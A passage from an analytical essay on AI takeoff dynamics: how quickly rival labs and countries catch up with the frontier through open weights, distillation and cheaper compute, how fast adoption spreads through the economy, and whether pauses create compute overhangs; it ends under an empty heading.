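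| Davidson, 2023 | AI that can do 20% of cognitive work | AI that can do all of it | Typically three years |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people | AI vastly better than people at all professions | 60% chance within 30 years |

AI 2027 describes a detailed scenario in which AI surpasses the best programmers in March 2027. In the version where the leading company keeps racing, AI reaches superintelligence nine months later, by the end of that year. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By November, according to Mowshowitz, the acceleration METR measured was several months ahead of the scenario. These results can both be right, since AI may speed up research sooner than expected while still falling short on other measures.

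Patel's figure of two years is the gap between the dates he expects for the two milestones, not a direct estimate of the length. Christiano's 2022 estimate of a 30% chance of a fast takeoff can't be compared with these lengths, because his test measures growth in world output.

The AI Impacts survey suggests that AI researchers as a group expected a much slower last step than people who write scenarios about it. Respondents were asked to assume that AI better than people at every task already existed, so doubts about whether it would arrive soon can't explain their caution. But they answered in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT and long before anyone had measured AI speeding up AI research.

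## How quickly do rivals catch up with the leader?

Rivals usually match the best public AI models within a year, and often within a few months. They learn from published research, from each other's former employees and from the models themselves. A lead could still decide the race if progress became so fast that a few months made a large difference, or if the leader had much better models that it hadn't released.

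### Measured lags

Many of the followers release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. The leaders' best models are closed, so customers can use them only through services that those companies control.

Epoch AI estimated that open models were four months behind the frontier on its Capabilities Index, on average, from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the frontier was not yet clearly ahead of it. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older frontier model if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This is a generous test, and the lag was six months when the open model's main score had to be higher.

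The average difference on a given day was 8 points. The frontier has been rising by about 15 points a year, so 8 points is a little over six months of progress, which fits the stricter test better.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open and closed, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The lag ranged from four to 14 months.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measured the lag in cyberattack skills only. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro about as well as one released five months before it.

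AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that hadn't been at the frontier, so AISI's overall figure of a four-to-seven-month lag may be too short for V4-Pro on long attacks. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

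The gap may not have kept shrinking. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the next version, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on a different set of cyber tests.

The estimated gap can depend more on the choice of test than on the choice of model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind the US frontier on an index from the company Artificial Analysis, but four to five months behind on Epoch's index. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of agent tasks and short coding problems, where K3 is strong.

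Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on benchmarks with private questions as on public ones. Some of the outside companies that run open models for private tests run them badly, which may explain part of the difference.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese model Kimi K3 rivalled the leading American models on important benchmarks, and Axios took this as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). But those benchmarks didn't cover cyberattacks. When AISI and its American counterpart tested K3 on tasks such as exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, it was far behind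 the leading American models (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*). Amodei's estimate may therefore have been about right.

### How often the lead changes

The leading American companies are much closer to one another. GPT-4 had the highest score on the Capabilities Index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, Epoch AI counted 17 models that held the top score, for a median of about seven weeks each.

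However, the lead changes hands between companies less often than the seven-week figure suggests, because that figure is based on models, not companies. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI's own o1 replaced it and led for another 98, so the company was ahead for more than six months. OpenAI also replaced its own leading model twice in 2025. Epoch AI also counted any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference was too small to be reliable.

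### How know-how spreads

Published research is the most open channel for learning a leader's methods. Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, and a year later OpenAI released its first GPT model, which used that design. Publication also helps leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that large labs still read the academic literature and can copy a smaller rival's methods as easily as the rival can copy theirs, especially if the rival's models are open.

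People also take what they know to new employers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and about three years later it became the first company to overtake GPT-4. These moves often favour richer employers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Staff moves therefore probably do more to keep American companies level with one another than to help Chinese companies catch up.

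A follower can also work out a method independently once it knows that the method exists. It took more than a year for an open model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, to match GPT-4. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* contrasts this with DeepSeek's release of the first really capable open reasoning model four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, although DeepMind had released limited information about it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because one success convinces others that the effort is worthwhile.

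Even a company that learned every detail of a rival's method on the day of release would have to train its own model. If that takes three months, the leader has three months to move further ahead.

### Training on a rival's outputs

In *distillation*, a developer trains its model on answers from a stronger one. The Standard's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026) describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and translated them. They then used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve one of Alibaba's models, without needing o1 again.

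A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents found that distillation had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip*. It is legal and common elsewhere too, but American companies forbid some uses. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. American officials have threatened sanctions. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments.

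How much distillation helps is uncertain, but Epoch AI estimates that it may let a lab reach similar abilities with several times less computing power. Distillation doesn't need much data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

But distilling a model into a much smaller one loses a lot of its ability. On a set of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5%. A distilled model of roughly the same working size scored 62%, and one about a twenty-fifth of the size scored 34%. Distilled models may also do worse on tests they weren't tuned for. They probably still need their own reinforcement learning to learn to reason through new kinds of problems.

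Distillation also requires a stronger model to learn from, so it can shorten a follower's lag but can't by itself put the follower ahead. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too much could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on whoever makes the breakthroughs.

### Theft and open release

Theft could be faster than any of these, because someone who copied a model's weights would have the leader's current system without having to train anything. In the scenario *AI 2027*, China steals the weights of the leading American company's model. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres, which would help a rival more slowly than weights would. Espionage also helped the Soviet Union build its first atomic bomb, but the first Soviet test still came four years after the first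 American one, partly because the country had to produce the uranium and plutonium. Someone who stole a model's weights would similarly need enough chips to run many copies.

An open release gives the weights to everyone, and nobody can take them back. Anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards. An open model may also be cheaper to run than a closed model with similar abilities. One full attempt at AISI's network attack task cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year.

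When a company releases an open model near the frontier, every lab behind it can build on that model. But the supply of such models depends on a few companies, and their policies can change. Meta once called open-source AI the path forward and later released a closed flagship model, while Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success.

### How much computing power a follower needs

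Followers have far fewer chips than the leading companies. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu (which makes the GLM models) combined. Followers can still catch up with an older frontier model because the computing power needed to train a model of any given ability keeps falling.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, and suggests that better data may account for most of the decline. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of about three- to fourfold a year.

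*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* uses a different calculation and reaches a much higher estimate. For each level of ability, it compares the first model to reach that level with later models that reached it using less computing power. It includes savings from distillation and other training after the initial stage, which many lower estimates leave out. The computing power needed fell 57-fold each year by the weighted average and 16-fold by the median.

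These results are fragile. The fall was about twofold at one level of ability and 30,000-fold at another. A critic objected that such a wide spread showed the method was unreliable, and that later models were more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks. The critic also thought the threefold estimate for catching up was too low. The analysis's forecast for the following year has a wide range that reflects such doubts. It is a 20-fold fall, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

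We can use these figures to estimate how long a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power must wait to match the leader's current model.

| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Wait until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months |
| 20-fold | 9 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

If the fall is 20-fold and the follower's computing power triples every year, the wait is also about seven months, which happens to be the average Chinese lag. If the fall is threefold and computing power grows at the same rate, the wait is just over a year.

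These figures measure how quickly followers can repeat earlier work, not how quickly research advances the frontier. The 60-fold figure therefore shouldn't replace the much lower estimates of software progress used to judge whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

### Chips and secrecy

Export controls are meant to preserve the leader's advantage in computing power. For years, Chinese companies got around them partly by renting chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. The United States has since tightened the rules on renting, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases as a result. On November 16, 2026, Washington announced further limits on sales to China. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that China's lag could grow to nine months as chips become harder to rent and models harder to distil.

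Epoch AI also thinks the lag is unlikely to shrink much over the next two or three years, but is less sure about the longer term. China could make more of its own chips, and companies can still smuggle or rent some. Export controls may also encourage distillation, since a follower short of chips has more reason to learn from another company's model.

Companies can protect their methods more directly by publishing less. Anthropic said it removed evidence from METR's assessment to protect its methods. Labs can also make distillation harder by showing customers a model's answers but not its reasoning. The strongest protection is to keep the model inside the company, where rivals can't use it, but then the company can't sell it to the public.

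### Leads that outsiders can't see

Lags between public releases don't account for models that companies are already using internally. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. The public first got a model with a similar score, Claude Fable 5, on June 9. If the February version was already that capable, which isn't certain, Anthropic was three and a half months ahead of anyone who had to wait for the public release.

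Followers also hold back models before releasing them, so we shouldn't add three and a half months to every measured lag. The public lag is too short only if leaders hold theirs back for longer. Leaders may well do so, because they have more to lose from distillation and their models raise more safety concerns. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing by American labs could add about a month.

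Lags can also look short because people usually measure them backwards, from the follower's model to an older one that was equally good. When the leader makes a jump, this lag doesn't change, although the follower now has further to go. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) shows that in June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model 3.4 months older, while Claude Fable 5 scored 60.

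A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to match the leader's present model. scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese models and projected that they would reach Mythos Preview's estimated score in March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced the model. The trend in Moonshot's models alone implied a lag of about eight and a half months. Both figures are forecasts, but the forward-looking lag is the kind that matters for a takeoff.

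### Why the same lag can become a larger gap

How much the four-month lag matters depends on how fast the frontier is moving. The table shows how many index points the leader would gain in the time the follower needs to catch up.

| Speed of the frontier | 4-month lag | 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year, about the recent rate | 5 points | 9 points |
| Twice as fast | 10 points | 18 points |
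| Ten times as fast | 50 points | 88 points |

The rise from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra was about 41 points and took three and a half years. If progress became ten times as fast, a follower four months behind would trail the leader by more than 41 points.

But a faster frontier might also shorten the lag. If the follower always stayed 5 points behind, progress at ten times the present speed would cut its lag from four months to twelve days. Whether the lag stays the same in months or in points depends on what causes it. Building a data centre takes about as long however good the leader's AI is. Copying a method or distilling a model could get faster, especially if the follower has AI that can do much of the work.

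AI may also speed up the leader's research before it speeds up its rivals'. Epoch AI notes that frontier companies can run more copies of the best AI to help with their research, which could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in chips stayed the same. Past lags aren't a good guide to how well followers would keep up, because they have had only one or two years to respond to AI that is useful for research.

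### Can a few months decide the race?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the lag between the leading project and its rivals with the length of the takeoff. If the takeoff lasts only days or weeks, the first project will probably finish its takeoff before another project begins one, and it may gain a decisive strategic advantage. If the takeoff lasts many years, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. If its length is somewhere in between, either outcome is possible.

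We can test this by comparing the lags in this section with the takeoff lengths in earlier ones. The table shows how far through its takeoff the leader is when the follower's begins.

| Length of takeoff | 7-week lag | 4-month lag | 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months, as on the invented growth path | 40% | Finished | Finished |
| 9 months, as in *AI 2027* | 18% | 44% | 78% |
| 2 years, as Patel expects | 7% | 17% | 29% |
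| 3 years, as in Davidson's model | 4% | 11% | 19% |

On these figures, an American company would probably have to complete its takeoff within a few weeks to finish before its closest American rival began its own. The United States could finish before China began even if the takeoff lasted several months. A single winning country is therefore more likely than a single winning company, unless one company has a long, hidden lead.

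The percentages measure time, not capability. If progress speeds up during the takeoff, a leader 29% of the way through may be only slightly more capable than when it started, and would gain most of its advantage later.

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that even a gradual takeoff can give someone a decisive advantage. A takeoff can follow a smooth trend for years and still become so fast that a lead of a few months is worth as much as a lead of decades once was. A leader could also extend its lead by keeping its discoveries secret while learning from what others publish.

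One reply to Kokotajlo's argument is that followers speed up too. In the simple model of self-improvement described earlier, a seven-month lead grows into a huge advantage only if r, the returns to research, is well above 1. The argument is therefore strong if research keeps accelerating but weak if it soon meets diminishing returns, and takeoff could be gradual in either case.

The leader would also have to turn better AI into power over its rivals. Even a company with the best model may have only a small share of the world's chips, factories and weapons, and a country with nuclear weapons may be able to deter a more advanced opponent. scaling01 points out that chips would matter in a conflict because their number and quality limit how many copies of an AI a country can run. This makes a decisive advantage less likely for a small company with a clever method, but more likely for the United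 States, which has more chips as well as better models.

A leader that stopped selling its best models would protect them from distillation but lose some of the revenue that pays for its chips. That loss would be less of a deterrent near the end of the race, when investors might accept a few months without sales in return for a much larger payoff, and governments might also provide funding.

### What diffusion does to the pace

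Diffusion keeps more competitors in the race. Without cheap ways to catch up, Moonshot and DeepSeek might have fallen too far behind to put pressure on American companies. Diffusion also lets labs build on each other's discoveries, which can advance the frontier.

On the other hand, the spread of discoveries to rivals makes being first less valuable, which slowed both rivals in the patent-race example. Export controls and secrecy make a discovery more valuable to its owner, but they also leave fewer rivals close enough to threaten the leader.

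So far, easy copying hasn't discouraged investment. Companies sharply increased their spending between 2024 and 2026, although few models stayed on top for more than three months. A short lead may be profitable enough to justify the spending if customers are slow to switch, and rivals can't copy a data centre as easily as a training method. Companies may also be spending for a later prize that they don't expect to share. If they came to believe that rivals would also copy transformative AI within weeks, that reason for spending would be much weaker.

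Diffusion also makes a new model less likely to put one company far ahead of its rivals, but it doesn't necessarily make the takeoff longer. If rivals can copy each improvement in self-improving AI quickly enough, several could go through a sudden takeoff within weeks of one another.

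## Would crossing the line change the world at once?

AI could become far more capable within weeks without changing the economy or the balance of power nearly as fast. Companies would still have to build products with it, and customers would have to change how they work. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect this to take decades, however fast AI itself improves. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding reaches a similar conclusion from studying past industrial revolutions, and sees AI competition between countries as a long contest with no finish line. Their critics reply that AI developers, hackers and armed forces could use a new system long before most businesses do.

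### Invention, products and adoption

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from research to economic change into stages that move at different speeds. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models. Companies turn the methods into products, such as a code editor with built-in AI. People and organisations then adopt the products and gradually change their habits, workplaces and laws to suit them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that methods can improve suddenly, but they consider sudden economic effects implausible because the later stages have speed limits that would remain however fast the methods improved.

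They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. *Lab vs. Life* points out that before ChatGPT, most people would have thought a transformation within decades was quite fast.

Electricity is their main example of slow adoption. Electric power barely showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners who switched to it gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. They had to work out these changes by experiment, in one industry after another.

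Self-driving cars show how products can lag behind methods. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar cycle, in which better cars collected better data and the data improved the cars. This took over two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people, so developers could expand testing only a little at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor add that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so AI may have to learn it separately in each workplace.

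Their medical example is weaker. A sepsis-prediction tool from the medical-records company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting the doctor's own diagnosis. The failure explains why hospitals are careful, but it doesn't show that good tools spread slowly.

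Radiology is a better test because the AI works well. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists, since AI would outperform them within five years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides based on the essay, Narayanan notes that forecasters expect the profession to grow for decades. The expected growth doesn't seem to be due to any known skill at which radiologists still beat AI.

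### Ding's long contest

Many scholars of international politics have thought that countries rise by dominating a few new industries. In ECIPE (2025), a podcast transcript, Ding gives the usual examples of Britain with cotton textiles and Germany with chemicals. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues instead that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, matter most, and that the advantage goes to countries that apply them throughout the economy. He calls this "diffusion", meaning the adoption of a technology by its users, not the spread of know-how between developers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* compares the first theory to a sprint and Ding's to a marathon.

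Ding was applying this argument to AI by January 2022, before ChatGPT's release, according to Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race for AI* (2022). In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he writes that the United States is training for the wrong race. Many American officials expect a sprint to AGI that ends within a few years and gives the winner a permanent lead. Ding told the South China Morning Post, in an interview partly reprinted in *China vs. USA* (2026), that he expects a contest that lasts decades and has no obvious finish line.

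Ding again uses electricity as his example. The Soviet Union was a leading innovator, but by 1970 the United States used electricity most widely. He would therefore judge a country less by its best laboratories than by whether small businesses in Iowa or the Chinese province of Qinghai can use what those laboratories invent.

By that standard, neither country is clearly ahead. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a McKinsey survey in which 56% of organisations in Greater China and 57% in North America used AI commercially. But China had about 2 million factory robots in 2024, five times as many as the United States. Many of those robots don't use advanced AI, though a country used to running them may find it easier to adopt better ones.

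Ding's history covers only a few industrial revolutions, and none of the technologies behind them could do their own research. It also deals more with economic strength than with weapons. The atomic bomb changed the balance of power within weeks of its first test, without businesses having to adopt it. So even if Ding is right that economic competition has no finish line, military competition could still have one.

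### What the adoption figures show

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI. In November 2025 it broadened the question from use in "producing goods or services" to use in any business function, so earlier answers aren't comparable. The share of businesses answering yes to the new question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis published in August 2026.

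If adoption continued at that pace in a straight line, it would take almost ten years to reach 80% of firms. If it followed an S-shaped curve through the same two points, it would take about seven. That is faster than electricity spread, but the question counts a firm as an adopter even if it only uses a chatbot for the occasional letter.

Businesses have also predicted their own adoption of AI well. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that about 9% planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and actual use by the end of June was in line with that. At the end of the year, firms expected use to reach 22% within six months, and it did so only slightly late. A sudden change in AI's usefulness should have surprised some of them.

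AI use varies widely by firm size and sector. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in spring 2026, AI was used by 37% of firms with at least 250 employees, and by about 40% of firms in the information sector but 14% in retail. Use didn't change significantly among firms with fewer than 20 employees. Because large firms are more likely to use AI, the 18% of firms using it around the end of 2025 accounted for 32% of employment, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026).

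Surveys of workers give higher figures still. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals were using generative AI for work in November 2025. Some may use it without their employer knowing, which a survey of businesses would miss.

How much people use AI matters as well. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The same study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that AI made those hours about a quarter more productive.

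ChatGPT's early growth is weak evidence of rapid adoption for the same reason. It reached 100 million users in about two months, but *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), also by Narayanan and Kapoor, says the number of users had apparently only doubled a year later. Growth later picked up, and Altman said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week.

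Their guide also reports that almost a year after OpenAI introduced reasoning models, fewer than 1% of users tried one on any given day. Use rose sharply with GPT-5 because ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically. So although people can be slow to learn to use AI, a product update can sometimes make that learning unnecessary.

### Revenue and profit

The AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than the number of firms using AI. At the growth rates Todd estimated for 2025 and early 2026, revenue would rise about three- to fourfold in eight months. The share of American firms using AI rose by only about a fifth. Consumers and foreign customers explain part of the difference, but existing business users are probably also spending far more than before. The Census series therefore understates how fast AI use is growing.

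AI companies' revenue is still small compared with the world economy. Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, and The Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion in August. Together, these are about 0.1% of world output. Davidson's 20% mark, described earlier, is roughly $10 trillion a year. The two companies' combined revenue would reach that in a little over three years if it quadrupled annually, or in six and a half years if it doubled annually. Customers may gain more from AI than they pay for it, so its economic effect could reach $10 trillion before its sales do.

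Profits have changed less. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the hard part comes after a company starts using a product. It could also mean that competition is making companies pass their savings on to customers, in which case AI could raise productivity without raising profits.

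Overall, the figures suggest that the economy has changed gradually so far. They are weaker evidence of what would happen after a sudden advance, because AI can't yet replace most of the workers who use it.

### AI as a remote employee

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that AI fits into existing work far more easily than earlier technologies did. A lawyer can consult it much as they would a junior colleague. AI that could do everything a remote employee does would take instructions in ordinary language and use the same email and software. Its employer wouldn't need to rebuild the office the way factory owners had to rebuild their factories for electricity, and the AI could help with any reorganisation still needed.

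People have also started using AI without waiting for their institutions. The AI Futures Project cites surveys in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that such figures often include routine tasks such as transcribing notes. In the American Medical Association's survey, about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The 76% and 12% figures are so far apart that they probably measure different things.

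The project also rejects the lesson from self-driving cars. Some teenagers can drive passably after 10 or 20 hours of practice, so the two decades may mainly reflect how much data current AI needs to learn. This is a good argument about how long learning to drive should take, but an AI that learned faster would still have to prove to regulators and insurers that it was safe.

AI employees would remove some barriers to adoption more easily than others. A company could give them its documents on the first day, but it would still have to decide what they may do unsupervised and who is liable for their mistakes. Companies that refused to change might lose customers to new companies designed around AI. The speed of adoption would then depend on how fast customers switched, which could take years in banking or medicine but much less time in software.

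### Users who don't have to wait

An AI laboratory can use its own models before it has a product to sell. It also knows how to use them and faces little regulation. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks that slow adoption elsewhere would hardly affect an intelligence explosion. If a laboratory automated its research and had enough computing power for experiments, its AI could go through a whole takeoff while most firms were still using the previous version.

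Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even self-improving AI couldn't remove barriers outside the laboratory by improving its own design. But they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligent AI to help overcome the barriers outside the laboratory, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape. The two sides have one of their deepest disagreements over whether it could, and today's adoption figures can't settle it.

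In a May 2026 post in *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers can also skip the slow process of organisational adoption. Their case against sudden disaster depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society prepares. AISI's simulated network attack cost an estimated $46 per attempt with an open model, so a small group could afford thousands of attempts. Defenders can use AI to find the same flaws, but hospitals and small businesses are often slow to install the fixes.

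Governments could also adopt AI before the wider economy does. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025, and in a survey cited by the AI Futures Project, 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week. Neither figure shows that AI has changed military power. But Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their essay, so their argument doesn't rule out a sudden military advantage.

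### Factories, permits and power

Physical work would limit AI's effects even if cognitive work became free. If design and paperwork made up a fifth of the cost of a house, free AI would make the house at most 20% cheaper, and builders would still need months to put it up. The AI Futures Project agrees that AI faces more barriers in industry than in offices, especially where companies must build robots and refit factories, though it doesn't think the barriers are insurmountable.

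Regulation slows some uses more than others. Medical devices need approval, and American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention the European Union's requirements for high-risk AI, but The National Law Review reports that the EU has postponed these to December 2027 and August 2028, so they can't have had much direct effect on adoption yet. The delay also shows that governments can relax such limits when they want AI to spread faster.

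Chips and electricity would limit how many AI workers could run at once. On Davidson's estimate, described earlier, a laboratory that had just trained AI able to do all cognitive work could run about a billion copies on all the chips it used for training, compared with roughly 3.6 billion human workers worldwide. But if each copy needed a hundred times as much computing power as he assumed, the same chips would run only 10 million, about the size of the Dutch workforce. The laboratory would then have to choose between using the copies for its own research and serving customers, and it might well choose research. A shortage of chips could therefore delay AI's economic effects more than the takeoff itself.

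### Which finish lines are left

These arguments affect the candidate finish lines differently.

| Finish line | If adoption takes decades | If national power follows adoption | If developers and attackers needn't wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | Gives a head start, not a victory | Matters less than using it widely | Matters for what its owner can do in-house |
| Automated AI research | Speeds up research, but not adoption | History has no comparable case | Could be decisive |
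| Superintelligence | Not decisive if outside barriers hold | History has no comparable case | Could be decisive |
| Decisive strategic advantage | Possible only through military or cyber uses | Unlikely through economic growth alone | Possible if defenders respond too slowly |
| Market leadership | No single finish | No single finish | No single finish |

AGI is the weakest of these as an economic finish line, especially if it is defined by economically valuable work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect work to lose much of its value once AI makes it cheap, while people move to tasks that AI can't yet do. A company could then automate nearly everything people were paid to do in 2026, but by that time the definition would cover different tasks.

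The claim that there is no finish line is convincing for economic competition, but it would need a further argument to cover other kinds. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, warns that the United States won't beat China simply because OpenAI's models score higher than Chinese ones. That is true if both countries keep using each new generation of AI. But this long contest depends on nobody gaining a decisive advantage first, so anyone who sees even a 10% chance of that happening has reason to care about both the long contest and the race for a decisive advantage.

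Preparing for both a sudden and a gradual change can be difficult, because they sometimes call for opposite policies. For example, keeping the best model secret protects a laboratory's lead but delays adoption in its own country.

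## Would slowing the race make the last step slower or more sudden?

Slowing AI development could make the last step either slower or more sudden. If companies stop training better models but keep buying chips and developing ideas, progress may jump when they resume. A limit that applies during the takeoff is more likely to stretch it out, but a company that slows down alone can do so only until its rivals catch up. In the second half of 2026, the heads of several leading American AI companies supported a joint slowdown, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own work, but progress at the frontier hasn't measurably slowed so far.

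### The case for starting early

An *overhang* is a stock of unused inputs, such as computing power, that allows a rapid jump in AI capabilities once a limit on development ends. Altman used the idea in 2023 to argue for building AGI soon. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". He expected an early start to leave a smaller overhang and make coordination easier.

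*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a post from the same year, reconstructs the argument in more detail, though the two people who wrote it didn't fully accept it. It has three steps:

1. A gradual takeoff is safer than a sudden one, because it leaves more time to prepare.
2. A takeoff is more likely to be gradual if it starts early, while there are few frontier labs, most of them take the risks seriously, and there are few spare chips.
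3. A month during the takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because people can then study very powerful systems directly.

On this view, a leading lab may make the world safer by using all the chips it can get now, even if that makes AGI arrive sooner. A late, gradual takeoff would be safer still, but the post describes it as less likely.

One reader objected that companies can't choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. Another replied with invented odds. If overhangs matter, moving faster might raise humanity's chance of survival from 5% to 50%, and if they don't, it might lower the chance from 1% to zero. With those figures, moving faster improves the overall odds of survival even if the chance that overhangs matter is only 3%. But the result depends almost entirely on the assumed jump to 50%, which nobody has measured.

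### What builds up during a pause

The size of an overhang depends on what continues during the pause. Suppose the frontier normally rises 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, half from more computing power and half from better software, and companies then stop training better models for a year. Without the pause, the frontier would be 30 points higher after two years.

| What continues during the pause | Jump when the pause ends | Time until the frontier is 30 points higher |
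|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 3 years |
| Chip purchases | 7.5 points | 2.5 years |
| Chip purchases and software research | 15 points | 2 years |

In the last case, the pause doesn't delay the 30-point mark, but it replaces a year of steady progress with a jump, so researchers never get to study the models in between. A real jump would take some time, because companies would still have to train the larger models and fix whatever went wrong.

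Extra chips could also shorten the takeoff. If the supply of chips tripled every year, companies would have nine times as many after a two-year pause. Gan assumes that quadrupling research computing power doubles the speed of research. If so, research would be three times as fast after the pause, and a takeoff that would have lasted three years might last one.

However, companies buy chips partly because they expect to train better models with them. If a law banned that training for two years, investors would have less reason to pay for data centres. If the supply of chips grew by only 50% a year, it would be 2.25 times as large after two years, and the same takeoff would last two years. Purchases probably wouldn't stop, because companies would still need chips to serve their customers.

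Racing can create an overhang too. ChatGPT's release helped bring in the money for chips that could later make a takeoff sudden. OpenAI's own plans to spend about $1.4 trillion are hard to reconcile with the aim of starting while chips are scarce. According to a footnote in the 2023 post, the overhang might not be smaller early on if the race intensifies.

The argument about coordination has also become weaker, because moving quickly has not kept the number of competitors small. In 2023 the post could describe all the frontier labs as Western, but Chinese labs are now only about seven months behind.

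### Early time and late time

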